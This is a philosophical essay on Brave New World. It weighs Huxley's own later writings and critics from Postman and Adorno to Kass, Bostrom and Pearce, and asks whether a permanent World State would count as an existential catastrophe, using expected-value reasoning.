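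Bales also says that because labradors have simpler minds, respecting their agency is probably quite different from respecting a human's. He doesn't say that it requires less. If it did, the Epsilon's case would be difficult, because the more the Hatchery damaged an embryo, the less its makers would owe to the adult's autonomy. We could answer that the damage wronged an individual who could have had a better mind. But that answer wouldn't apply to a state that bred people with minds like the lift operator's without damaging anyone. We would then have to object to the makers' motives and the insult to equal standing, which are harder to prove than brain damage.

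*Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…* argues that the wrongness of building artificial servants is not a sufficient reason to make it a crime. That argument is for limiting what a government may forbid, so it does not defend the World State, where the government makes the servants itself.

Petersen and Bales both focus on servants who want to serve from the moment they exist. Bales notes that real AI systems might not start out this way, because developers may change a system's desires during machine-learning training. If the system already mattered morally and wanted something else, he says, the change might amount to brainwashing. He sets that problem aside, and Petersen's defence would not cover it.

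## What is the novel a warning against?

Bales and Petersen use the Deltas as a test case about servants, but most people who bring up *Brave New World* mean it as a warning, whether against cloning, antidepressants, television, advertising or economic planning. They all recoil from the same scenes, which can hide how little they agree about what went wrong.

Suppose that adults who knew history and had read Shakespeare considered the alternatives and chose to live as Lenina does, with golf, feelies and soma. They are as cheerful as the World State's citizens, but nobody deprived them of oxygen as embryos or played them slogans in their sleep as children, and any of them can leave. Readers who object only to how the World State produces contentment should have no objection to this society. Those who still think something has gone badly wrong are objecting to the contentment itself.

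### Huxley the planner

Huxley's first target was H. G. Wells, whose novel *Men Like Gods* (1923) describes a healthy, happy and scientific utopia. Huxley told a friend in 1931 that he was writing about "the horror of the Wellsian Utopia" (quoted in Nicol). Wells took it personally and said that a writer of Huxley's standing had "no right to betray the future".

Huxley supported scientific planning. Farrell quotes essays from the same years as the novel in which Huxley argued that civilization would have to take control of its growing populations to survive. He cared about who would be in control. A humanist ruler would aim at people of the best physical, intellectual and moral quality, in a society "not static but deliberately progressive". An economist ruler, serving industrialists and financiers, would want as many customers as possible with as few tastes and needs as possible. The World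 State is what the economist would build. But Farrell points out that Huxley thought its main features, including eugenics, central control by an elite and propaganda, were necessary to prevent a collapse.

Read alongside these essays, the novel is a warning about useful tools in the wrong hands, but Mond is a problem for this reading. On this reading, the Controllers do wrong because they breed people to be customers, and a humanist could breed happy people without doing wrong. Yet Mond, who runs the World State, is about as humanist as rulers get. He gave up physics with regret, knows Shakespeare and thinks *Othello* better than the feelies.

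Huxley objected to more than the rulers' motives. In *Boundaries of Utopia* (1931), which Farrell quotes, he argued that some experiences are precious because they are rare, so an egalitarian state would have to set up secret societies, religious sects and "even witches' covens" to let everybody feel superior to somebody. If he was right, even the fair version could not make everyone happy. But he was generalizing from a few cases. Crowds do spoil beaches, but people don't enjoy a friendship less because others have friends too.

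These essays are awkward for some people who cite the novel. Riley Sanders, writing in *The Forum: Journal of History*, faults the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama for assuming that Huxley opposed eugenics. The correction is fair, but it doesn't show that Fukuyama is wrong to find the Hatchery horrifying, because a novelist can depict a danger accurately while misjudging his own proposals.

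### Slaves who love their servitude

In 1946, after the rise of Hitler, a second world war and Hiroshima, Huxley wrote a foreword for a new edition. He says there that the story's most serious defect is that the Savage can choose only between "an insane life in Utopia" and a primitive life in an Indian village that is hardly less strange. In 1931 he had been amused by the idea that people have free will so that they can choose between insanity and lunacy, but he now thought that sanity was possible, though rare.

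Huxley said that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles from the World State living inside the Reservation. They would own and run things locally and co-operatively, following ideas from the land reformer Henry George and the anarchist Peter Kropotkin. They would make science and technology serve people instead of adapting people to machines. Their religion would be the search for direct knowledge of a God or Tao, which Huxley called "man's Final End". They would judge an action first by whether it helped people towards that end, and only then by whether it served the greatest happiness.

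This is an objection to contentment itself. On this view, the people of the fair version chose their life freely but are still pursuing the wrong thing, and may never find out. Readers who don't share Huxley's religion have little reason to accept this objection, and he gives no argument for it in the foreword. Farrell thinks the novel is better without the third option, because the deadlock between Mond and the Savage does more justice to the problem than any practical scheme. Farrell may be right about the novel, but the foreword shows that Huxley had stopped believing the deadlock was real.

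The rest of the foreword is about politics, and its argument is different. Clubs, firing squads and mass imprisonment are inefficient, Huxley says, and an efficient totalitarian state would rule over slaves who needed no coercion "because they love their servitude". He predicted that the most important Manhattan Projects of the future would be government inquiries into "the problem of happiness". The rulers would need four inventions:

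- better techniques of suggestion, beginning in infancy and later using drugs
- a science of human differences, to match each person to a job
- a substitute for alcohol and narcotics that did less harm and gave more pleasure
- a foolproof system of eugenics, which would take generations

He had set the story six hundred years ahead, but now thought that "the horror may be upon us within a single century".

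Three years later he put the same case to George Orwell in a letter, reprinted by Letters of Note in *1984 v a brave new world*. Huxley praised *Nineteen Eighty-Four* but doubted that a policy of "the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely. He expected rulers to discover within a generation that conditioning infants and hypnotizing people under drugs worked better than prisons, and that they could satisfy their lust for power just as fully "by suggesting people into loving their servitude".

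Lust for power is an odd motive to attribute to Mond, who describes his job as a sacrifice. Huxley seems to have noticed this, since he wrote in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958) that Orwell's rulers exercise power for its own sake, while the Controllers want above all to keep their subjects from making trouble.

A larger difficulty is explaining why we should call it servitude if the servants love it. In the 1958 book, Huxley answers with a comparison to habeas corpus, the order by which an English judge can make a jailer produce a prisoner in court. He argues there could never be a habeas mentem for captive minds, because a manipulated person thinks he is acting freely and would never complain. Other people can see that he is not free, so his servitude is "strictly objective". In his 1962 talk *The Ultimate Revolution*, Huxley describes the danger as people being made to enjoy a state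 of affairs that "by any decent standard" they ought not to enjoy.

If the servitude consists in somebody else controlling your mind, there is none in the fair version, where nobody controls anyone else's mind. Huxley would then be condemning only the way the World State produces contentment. But the fair version could also fail a "decent standard" for what people ought to enjoy, and then we need to know where that standard comes from.

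In 1958 Huxley tried to base the case for freedom on biology. He argued that human beings vary more than the members of any other species and are only moderately sociable, more like wolves or elephants than ants. He concluded that freedom is a great good for them and regimentation a great misfortune. The argument works well for us but fails for the Deltas. The World State grows them in batches of identical twins and makes them hate solitude, so Mond could reply that he has removed the facts the argument depends on.

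### Drowning in distractions

In 1958 Huxley mainly argued that he had been too optimistic about when his dystopia would arrive. In 1931 he had expected a long interval between a world with too little order and one with too much, but he now thought the nightmare was "just around the next corner". He blamed two impersonal forces, over-population and over-organization. Over-population would make poor countries poorer and cause unrest, which would push their governments into taking more power. Mass production would lead to over-organization because it favours big companies and big governments.

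These have not done well as forecasts. Huxley thought it "a pretty safe bet" that within twenty years every over-populated poor country would be under some form of totalitarian rule, but Indian voters removed their government in a free election in 1977, a year before his deadline. He also suspected that intelligence was declining because medicine kept alive people with hereditary defects, but average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century.

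Huxley's writing about methods of control has lasted better. He noted that American doctors were writing 48 million prescriptions a year for tranquillizers and that patients refilled most of them. He thought a dictator who wanted a drugged population would probably only need "to make the pills available". He called soma "a political institution" because the daily ration insured the rulers against unrest while giving people something they enjoyed.

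Huxley thought entertainment had a similar effect. Early believers in a free press had expected propaganda to be either true or false. They had not foreseen a huge industry producing irrelevant material, and had overlooked "man's almost infinite appetite for distractions". He argued that a society whose members spend much of their time in the worlds of sport and soap opera will find it hard to resist people who want to manipulate it.

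In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the American media critic Neil Postman wrote that Orwell feared the people who would ban books, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. Postman thought Americans were proving Huxley right without any help from a government, because television had turned their news, politics and religion into entertainment. He described an 1854 debate in Peoria, Illinois, where Stephen Douglas spoke for three hours and Abraham Lincoln then told the audience to go home for dinner and come back for four more hours of talk. On network television in Postman's day, the average shot lasted three and a half seconds. He argued that readers have to follow an argument and can check it for contradictions, whereas television producers have to supply something pleasant to look at.

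Postman's contrast fits Huxley's essays of 1958 better than it fits the novel. Mond bans books, and the state gives Delta babies electric shocks until they fear books, which would be unnecessary if the feelies were enough to keep people from reading. Television has not always made people passive either. Film of the police turning dogs and fire hoses on black protesters in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 helped to win support for civil rights laws.

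Postman said the people of the World State suffered because they didn't know what they were laughing about or why they had stopped thinking. So he condemns contentment only when it replaces thought, and the fair version seems to escape this objection because its people thought carefully before choosing it. But he could reply that after thirty years of feelies the founders may have lost the habit of following an argument, and their children may never have acquired it. They would still be free to leave, but they would understand less and less why anyone might want to.

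Huxley thought people with plenty of food and entertainment might give up freedom, as a bird that can feed itself without flying soon gives up flying. He cited opinion polls in which most American teenagers had no faith in democratic institutions and would have been happy for experts to rule them, as long as the boom continued. If he and Postman are right, it may be impossible to keep the fair version fair, because contentment that began innocently would eventually make people as submissive as the Controllers do.

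In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley approvingly quotes a bolder claim from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. Fromm regarded neurotic symptoms as a good sign because they show that a person is still fighting. He thought the most hopeless cases were people who fit perfectly into an unhealthy society, and that the better they fit, the sicker they were. Lenina's cheerfulness would then be a sign that she is sick. But if misery and cheerfulness are both evidence that a society is sick, nothing its members feel could count against the diagnosis, so Fromm needs some other way to show that the society is unhealthy.

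### Adorno's complaint

In *Prisms*, Theodor Adorno argued that the World State has to manufacture stupidity. He also thought Huxley had set up the problem wrongly by accepting Mond's claim that people must choose between happiness and a life with truth, art and deep feeling. A reader who accepts this choice but dislikes the World State has to defend suffering, as the Savage does when he claims the right to typhoid.

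Adorno denied that comfort makes people shallow. As a Marxist, he thought that what people want depends on the society they live in. People who had never feared hunger, and whom nobody needed as customers, might want quite different things from what we want now. He therefore blamed the dullness of Mond's London on a system that keeps people consuming so that production can continue. He also thought that a feeling unconnected to anything worth being happy about is hardly happiness. He considered Huxley a puritan who could not tell freeing sex from degrading it, and he found Lenina's shamelessness more attractive than Huxley had intended.

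Most of this condemns the way the World State makes its people. Adorno would probably say that nobody who was really free from want would choose even the fair version. We could reply that well-fed people in rich countries have watched a great deal of television without anyone forcing them, as Huxley's teenagers did. Adorno could answer that those teenagers grew up surrounded by salesmen. No large society has yet been free of both want and salesmen, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

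His complaint about the false choice is stronger, and Huxley had partly conceded it in 1946. By then Huxley no longer thought people had to choose between comfort and depth, but he hadn't yet described a place that offered both.

### Island

Huxley tried to describe a better society in *Island* (1962), his last novel. Will Farnaby, a cynical English journalist, is shipwrecked on Pala, an island whose people have combined Buddhism with Western science. They use nearly all of the World State's methods, including a drug, infant conditioning, looser family ties and a form of eugenics.

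Palanese mothers, like the nurses in the Hatchery, condition babies. While a mother feeds her baby, she strokes it, brings it into contact with another person or an animal, and repeats the word "good", so that the child learns to connect strangers and animals with pleasure. The Palanese cheerfully admit that this is pure Pavlov. Doctors test small children for signs that they may grow up to be bullies or dictators, and give some of them capsules. Many couples use frozen sperm from gifted donors for one of their children. Each child belongs to a club of about twenty families and can move in with any of them when life at home is difficult.

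In Huxley's *Island*, the Palanese drug, moksha-medicine, comes from a mushroom. Young people first take it after a dangerous rock climb that marks their coming of age, and they take it to see more clearly rather than to forget. Trained birds fly around the island calling "Attention!" In the London of *Brave New World*, children get chocolate cream when somebody dies, and nobody mourns. On Pala, a dying woman's family keep her awake and talk her through her death, and they grieve.

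So by 1962 Huxley can't have been warning against drugs or conditioning as such. He had shown signs of this in 1958, when he listed *Walden Two*, Skinner's novel about a conditioned commune, among the attempts to cure over-organization. He objected to the World State's drugs and conditioning because they leave people less aware and less able to look after themselves. In a May 1962 address, *Utopias, Positive and Negative* (1963), he separated "near-in" utopias, where people like ourselves have solved their problems in unfamiliar ways, from "far-out" ones. Pala is surely near-in, since its people still fall in love, quarrel and lose husbands in climbing accidents.

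*Island* answers Adorno, but it leaves a problem about consent. Neither the Palanese baby taught to love strangers nor the Delta baby taught to hate roses agreed to it, and a reader who thinks it wrong to shape a child's desires for a purpose should object to both. Huxley could reply that a child who trusts people can do more things, while a Delta who fears books can do fewer. That seems right, but he would then be judging conditioning by its results, as Mond does.

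The ending of *Island* also supports Mond's argument. A dictator from a neighbouring country invades Pala for its oil, with the help of Pala's young Raja, who wants industry and motor scooters. Huxley imagined a good society that doesn't need World Control, then showed that it wouldn't last without protection from armies.

### The contented cow

Writers who oppose using technology to change human nature have made the most use of the novel in recent decades. Leon Kass, a doctor and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, told his readers to read it alongside the newspapers. He thought the "final technical conquest of his own nature" would almost certainly leave mankind feeble, and that man would "become a contented cow". He expected sameness, mediocrity, drug-induced contentment, debased taste and "souls without loves and longings".

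Kass's reasoning is better than his insult. He argued that humane motives would lead us to a society like the World State. We would use each new technique to relieve some kind of suffering, and nobody could object to any single step. But many kinds of suffering depend on things we value. People grieve because they loved someone, and they feel ashamed because they have standards. If we could remove the pain directly, the attachments that caused it would gradually weaken. Kass also thought the people of the World State wouldn't care about their condition even if somebody explained it to them, so he didn't expect them to want to go back.

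Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), argued that Huxley was right. He thought the greatest threat from biotechnology was that it might change human nature, and his examples were drugs already in common use. Doctors gave Prozac to unhappy women who lacked self-esteem and Ritalin to boys who couldn't sit still. He suggested that the two drugs, chosen by patients, parents and doctors rather than imposed by a Controller, were nudging both sexes towards the same self-satisfied and obedient personality.

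Fukuyama also thought that equal rights depend on an essential quality that all human beings share, which he called Factor X. If biotechnologists could breed some people to serve and others to rule, it would be hard to go on saying that all are equal. This objection applies to the castes, so it doesn't apply to the fair version, which has none. But he also thought that the people of the World State had stopped being fully human because they no longer struggle, love or make hard moral choices, and that objection does apply to the fair version. Kass would condemn the fair version even more firmly, because he would think its people were living like cows even if they had voted to.

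Both men need to explain why this is bad if the people themselves are content. Fukuyama saw the problem, and asked why anyone should go on feeling lonely or depressed just because human beings always have. He answered that our idea of a good life comes from human nature. But murder, jealousy and cruelty also come from human nature, so we need some other standard to choose which parts of it to keep.

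### Who did the stunting?

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, replies to both men and defends transhumanism, the movement that wants people to be free to improve their minds and bodies with technology. Bostrom agrees with Kass that Huxley's society is awful, calling it static, totalitarian and caste-bound, and its culture "a wasteland". But he says its people are the opposite of what transhumanists want, "subhuman rather than posthuman". Most of them have engineered mental disabilities, and the state discourages nearly everyone from independent thought. Huxley's story is therefore about people who use technology "to deliberately cripple moral and intellectual capacities", and we can learn nothing from it about using technology to strengthen them.

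Kass and Bostrom agree that the people in Brave New World are stunted, but they disagree about the cause. Kass blames the attempt to master human nature, whoever makes it, while Bostrom blames the ten Controllers. Bostrom says Kass has no evidence that such mastery will inevitably turn people into contented cows. He also thinks we should refuse much of what nature gives us, such as cancer, malaria and dementia.

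His remedy is to let individuals decide what to do with their own bodies, and to let parents decide about enhancing their children. He points out that governments ran the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century. People's attitudes also differ too much for one solution to be imposed on everyone. If some choose badly, others can educate and persuade them, but shouldn't ban the technology.

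The remedy works against the Hatchery, because no individual would choose oxygen starvation for himself. It works less well against soma, because nobody forces Lenina to take it, and the Americans in Huxley's figures went back to the chemist for more voluntarily. Bostrom answers that some people already live unworthy lives, and that this is no reason to take away everyone's right to choose. That is a reasonable answer about a few people, but it would be less comforting if nearly everyone chose soma, as Kass expects.

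Letting parents select their children's genes raises another difficulty. Bostrom argues that a child whose genes were selected has as much choice in life as one whose genes came by chance, and perhaps more, because health, intelligence and self-control open up more possibilities. But some parents might want a placid and obedient child. Bostrom allows society to step in when a genetic change is harmful. Someone then has to decide whether placidity is a harm, which brings back, on a small scale, an authority with a view about what people should be like.

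He would presumably regard the citizens of the fair version as poor role models and leave them alone. He objects to compulsion and crippling, and so to the way the World State makes its people. In this paper he does not ask what would happen if such a society could never change, though that question matters a great deal in his writing on existential risk.

### Enduring what you get

Bostrom's remedy would fail if freedom of choice led to the same outcome as central control. The political scientist Charles Rubin gives a reason to fear this, although he never mentions the novel. His *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008) replies to a later paper in which Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's idea of dignity as a quality that makes us want to bow. Kolnai found this quality in cats and landscapes as well as people, and Bostrom saw no reason why posthumans should lack it. Bostrom imagined a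 Plastic World, where people have complete power to remake themselves and their surroundings.

Rubin thinks Bostrom missed the point of his own source, Kolnai. For Kolnai, dignity shows in how we deal with things we didn't choose, and above all in being able to put up with them even if we never approve of them or come to like them. Nobody in Plastic World would need this ability, because they could change whatever they didn't like.

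Kolnai could almost have been thinking of the Hatchery. The state makes the lift operator like what it gives him, whereas the people of Plastic World get what they already like. The state has all the power in the first case and the individual has all of it in the second, but nobody in either has to put up with anything. Rubin's argument therefore condemns the contentment itself, even in the fair version.

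We can admire endurance without wanting to preserve hardship. Firefighters are brave, but that is no reason to start fires. If dignity depended on misfortune, we would have to regret the eradication of smallpox. Rubin could reply that he only wants some limits to remain, but some would remain even for very powerful people, as long as they lived with others. For example, a posthuman could redesign her own body and still find that the person she loved preferred someone else.

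Rubin is more convincing when he asks what people would do with so much freedom. He recalls Orwell's remark that machines which did all the work would be more likely to produce "little fat men" than Wells's godlike men of the future. We could all stay fit in a mechanized world, but many of us don't. Similarly, people with the power to become wiser might use it to become comfortable. But this prediction doesn't show that anyone who resisted the temptation would lack dignity.

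### A bad advertisement for happiness

David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, thinks the novel has done harm. In "Brave New World?", an essay of 2000, he complains that people use it as a symbol for any plan to make everyone happy, and so reject such plans without thinking about them. He considers the World State a poor utopia because soma gives a flat and unintelligent pleasure, science has stopped, and most of the population is deliberately made stupid. McCormick's *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?* quotes a passage in which Pearce points out that the Controllers could have used biotechnology to provide "life-long fulfillment and super-intellects for everyone" instead of castes.

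In a 2007 essay collected in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, Pearce (2017) explains what he would do instead. Twin studies suggest that each of us has a partly inherited level of well-being, to which we tend to return after good or bad luck. He argues that better surroundings can't lift people far above it, so even a perfect society would contain a good deal of misery. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres could produce constant bliss, but people in that state would stop responding to events around them and wouldn't look after their children.

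Pearce proposes changing our genes to raise our usual level of happiness while keeping the ups and downs, which he calls a life of "gradients". A failed project would still feel worse than a successful one, but better than our good days do now. As evidence that this is possible, he points to the few people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are exceptionally happy nearly all the time, though not uniformly so, and tend to be energetic, productive and creative.

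Gradients would avoid Veenhoven's objection that soma gives people the feeling of doing well without the information that normally comes with it. Pearce faults the World State for settling for so little, not for its citizens' contentment or for engineering it. He would see the fair version as a wasted opportunity.

It is not clear that Pearce can be as scornful as he sounds. He describes himself as a negative utilitarian, meaning he thinks preventing suffering should always come before creating pleasure. By that measure the World State does extremely well, so its shallowness and stagnation ought to bother him less than they bother most of us. He should be more troubled by the Reservations, where the Controllers let people suffer from infectious diseases.

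Charles McCormick replies to Pearce that rich people get new medical techniques first, and everyone else gets them when they are cheap and usually out of date. Even if everyone could have Pearce's improvements, he thinks two dangers would remain. One is that people who feel wonderful won't try to change an unjust society. He argues that social change often begins with the unhappy, and that we need some experience of pain to understand other people's. The other is that institutions would end up choosing the genes, "in the common good".

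The novel's two rebels offer conflicting evidence about the first danger. Bernard supports McCormick, because he questions the regime while he is miserable and rather likes it once he is popular. Helmholtz, who has succeeded at everything, becomes dissatisfied because he has more ability than his work can use, and he is the one who runs into the riot. Pearce could fairly cite Helmholtz, since Pearce says that happier people tend to explore more and are less likely to get stuck in a rut. But the hyperthymic people Pearce describes live among neighbours who are often unhappy and can tell them what is wrong. Nobody knows how a whole population of hyperthymic people would behave.

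McCormick's worry about institutions is harder to answer. Pearce's improved people would be clever and energetic, and their failures would still bother them a little. The World State exiles people to islands for those qualities. If one of its biologists discovered how to produce such people, Mond would probably read the paper with great interest and then suppress it, as he does the Bible.

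## Would a permanent World State be an existential catastrophe?

Mond wants the World State to last for ever, and nearly five centuries after the Nine Years' War nobody seems able to overthrow it. Its permanence may matter more than anything else about it, because a government that never falls decides how everybody will live from then on, whereas a bad government that falls after fifty years harms two or three generations.

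For this reason, some philosophers class certain dystopias with human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and an existential catastrophe as the destruction itself. He describes three ways in which humanity could lose its future. It could die out, its civilization could collapse for good, or it could enter an unrecoverable dystopia, "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Writers on the subject use the term "lock-in" for a state in which people can no longer change their society's values or institutions.

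In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord gave the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes over the globe and forces people into extremely constrained lives. Lenina would not recognise her own society in this description, because she can fly to New Mexico for her holidays.

### Where Ord and Bostrom would put it

Ord's classification can include Lenina's world, though, because he sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, his three types are undesired dystopias, which nobody wants; enforced dystopias, which some people want; and desired dystopias, which most people want.

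A society could survive even if nobody wanted it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined one that every citizen hates, with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. The system lasts because each person obeys for fear of the others. By contrast, in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the usual fictional example of an enforced dystopia, the Party wants the system and Winston Smith does not.

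The EA Forum entry takes its example of a desired dystopia from Bostrom. People gradually hand over their work, and then their lives, to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. The digital minds might insist that their lives were worth living, but nobody would be there to enjoy anything. This is worse than the World State in one way, since Lenina feels the pleasures that Mond supplies. Ord's examples, in chapter 5 of his book, are types of society rather than particular novels. They include worlds that give up technological progress altogether, worlds that never recognise some serious injustice, and worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion. The World State fits the first two descriptions, and its worship of Ford comes close to the third.

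Other writers on existential risk do name the novel. A guide to Ord's book from Shortform, a publisher of non-fiction summaries, illustrates desired dystopias with the television adaptation of *Brave New World*, which adds an AI program that controls society. In his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", Bostrom discussed the danger that a misguided world government might halt technological progress and use surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt, and he gave *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type.

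Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" sorts existential catastrophes differently. In one class, flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Technological maturity means close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. The World State belongs in another class, permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Mond's London resembles flawed realisation, but it is nowhere near technological maturity because the Controllers stopped most research.

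A society that had mastered nature could probably protect itself from asteroids and volcanoes indefinitely, but one that stopped learning early might be unable to. Ord estimates that natural hazards carry about a one in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century. At that rate, if the World State could do nothing about them, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, which Ord told Fitch is roughly what we would have left if we lasted as long as a typical species. But the Controllers can synthesise food, so a volcanic winter that ruined the harvest might not starve anybody.

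### Wanted by most, enforced on the rest

Most people in the World State want it, so by Ord's test it is a desired dystopia. It was an enforced one at first, when the Controllers were shooting and gassing people who resisted, and became a desired one some generations later, when most people alive had come out of the Hatchery, although its rulers' aims had not changed.

The World State is still enforced on misfits such as Bernard, who begs not to be exiled. Mond wants it more for other people than for himself. He calls happiness "a hard master", particularly other people's happiness, and he breaks the laws he makes. So the majority want the system because of what the Controllers did to them, and the Controllers maintain it knowing what people have lost to it.

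Some critics of Bostrom would say that this makes it more totalitarian. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, quotes the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself". If she was right, a regime that still needs many policemen has not yet achieved that aim. The chapter also argues that genocide meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, because its perpetrators try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. The Controllers did this to the Simple Lifers, the culture fans, and also Christians and parents, whose ways of life survive only on the Reservations.

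Enforced and desired dystopias present rebels with different problems. People trapped in Alexander's society already agree, so they need only a way to act together. A rebel in Oceania has to defeat the Party, but he can hope that millions of others secretly hate it. A rebel in a desired dystopia would first have to persuade people that something was wrong. In the World State, nurses have trained people not to listen, and when John tried to free the Deltas, they attacked him.

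So a desired dystopia is likely to last longer, and it is also harder to be sure that it is a dystopia, because people usually have some idea of what is good for them, and these people want to stay. The EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as "a civilization devoid of most value", a weaker condition than Ord's "little or no value". A hedonist would see considerable value in two thousand million people enjoying themselves, so the World State may not meet Ord's condition but still meet the Forum's, if people could have had something much better.

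### Could anything undo it?

On either account, the World State would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent or nearly so. Mond thinks it is the "stablest equilibrium in history", and says that China's was "hopelessly insecure by comparison". But Chinese emperors ruled, with interruptions, for more than two thousand years, and the World State is less than a quarter of that age. It is stable only as long as the people who might want to change it are unable to.

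The Controllers have removed the usual sources of change. They restrict science, while the College of Emotional Engineering helps to hide the restriction by telling everyone that science is everything. Knowledge of the past could also show people that it is possible to live differently. In chapter 3, Mond describes his predecessors' campaign against the past, which closed the museums, blew up monuments and suppressed every book published before A.F. 150. He tells John that they ban beautiful old things in particular, because beauty attracts people and the Controllers want them to like new things.

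Conditioning protects the World State's other means of control. A citizen who came across a history book would probably find it disgusting, and no neighbouring state exists to reprint it.

The World State could still end without a revolution. The Controllers know what is missing, and if enough of them changed their minds, they could open the museums and stop the pumps. If there were one chance in a thousand each year that they would, the World State would have less than one chance in a hundred of lasting 5,000 years. Because it depends on the opinions of ten people who will eventually die, it can be permanent only if its method of choosing successors is nearly perfect.

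The novel shows a clever way of choosing Controllers. Mond had to choose between doing physics on an island and joining the Controllers' Council, and anyone who cares more about truth than about other people's happiness will choose the island. Those who join the Council have therefore already given up the thing that might tempt them to change the system. But Mond's sighs suggest that the test is imperfect, and a Controller with deeper regrets might act on them.

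The islands are harder to judge. Their inhabitants think for themselves and can do real science, so they must know things that the rest of the world doesn't. They might one day persuade a Controller, or discover something the Controllers could not suppress. They might also discover a new weapon, which would threaten both the World State's permanence and its claim to have made extinction impossible. Huxley doesn't tell us how closely the Controllers watch the islands.

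The people of the Reservations could rebuild a different society if the World State fell, but they couldn't bring it down. On the whole, the novel describes a regime that would be very hard but not quite impossible to escape, which makes it a difficult case for the simplest definitions of existential catastrophe.

### Lost potential and lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, test several definitions of existential catastrophe on imaginary regimes much like Mond's. In one example, a totalitarian government takes over the earth and watches everybody so closely that no one can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and everyone dies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that most of the damage came much earlier, when the regime locked itself in, but a definition that counted only extinction would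 place the catastrophe at the eruption.

Bostrom's definition handles this example better. He counts as existential any risk of "permanent and drastic destruction" of our potential for desirable development. By this standard, a World State that nobody could escape would be an existential catastrophe however happy its people were, because nobody would write another *Othello*, do physics freely or find out whether there is a better way to live. Ord's idea of our potential also includes how good life could feel. He told Fitch that our peak experiences already far surpass our ordinary days and hint at what everyday life could one day be like, and Lenina's evenings would fall short of that.

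Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the example to give humanity a slight chance of escape, which is roughly the position in the novel. It seems wrong to say that entering such a regime is not an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to prevent it. But if people did escape, it would be odd to say that they had lost their potential permanently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Entering the regime would then be one catastrophe, and losing the last chance of escape would be another.

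On this definition, whether the World State is an existential catastrophe depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 1, and the future was worth 0.5 on average before the Nine Years' War. If Mond is right that the only alternative to World Control was destruction, the war may have left humanity with only a one in ten chance of surviving without World Control, which would reduce the value of the future to 0.05. If the World State is worth 0.1, the war was an existential catastrophe and the Controllers then doubled the expected value that remained. Founding the World State might therefore count as what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value. They take the word from J. R. R. Tolkien's name for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

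But suppose the survivors of the war had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding another fatal war by ordinary means. The expected value of their future was then 0.4, and the Controllers destroyed three-quarters of that value. In that case the same government, with the same contented Deltas, would be an existential catastrophe.

The loss may also have come in stages. The Controllers tried force for some years before they turned to the Hatchery, and people who remembered the old world could still have overthrown them then. If so, humanity lost some of its prospects when the Controllers took power and more when the last unconditioned generation died. If the danger of war has faded since then, Mond is passing up a chance to open up the World State. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would more naturally describe this as a missed eucatastrophe than as a catastrophe, because they think people find it easier to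 think about events than about things that fail to happen.

The two definitions may be closer than they look. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", losing it is equivalent to losing expected value, though she admits that her argument is not conclusive. If she is right, people who say that the World State destroyed humanity's potential also have to say what humanity's prospects were after the war. That seems correct, since a prisoner who was about to be shot loses little of his future when a judge commutes his sentence to life in prison.

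### Mond's trade in numbers

Let *p* be the chance that a free and open world dies out, *u* the average value of its future if it survives, and *v* the value of a World State that removes all risk of extinction. Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, but Mond's trade is the better bet only if *v* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *u*, the expected value of the open future.

Suppose an open world has a 20 per cent chance of destroying itself and will otherwise do half as well as it possibly could. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4 of the best possible future, so the World State is the better choice only if it is worth more than that. If the World State is worth only 0.1, the open world's risk of extinction would have to be over 80 per cent to justify choosing it.

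| Chance of extinction (*p*) | Average value if humanity survives (*u*) | Value of the open future | Better bet if the World State is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Open future |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | World State |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | World State |

In the third row, the World State would deprive humanity of nine-tenths of what it could have had. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but the World State would still be the right choice. To defend his society, Mond only has to show that the alternative was worse.

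Whether he can do so depends on *p*, which is smaller than the chance of a terrible war. Humanity survived the Nine Years' War, which was about as bad as a war can be. Suppose again that the free world had a one in 200 chance of such a war each year, and that one war in ten would kill everybody. The chance of extinction over five centuries would be about 22 per cent, close to the first row of the table. Mond can reply that he is planning for much longer than that. Over 5,000 years, the chance of extinction would rise to about 92 per cent, and the comparison would favour the World State.

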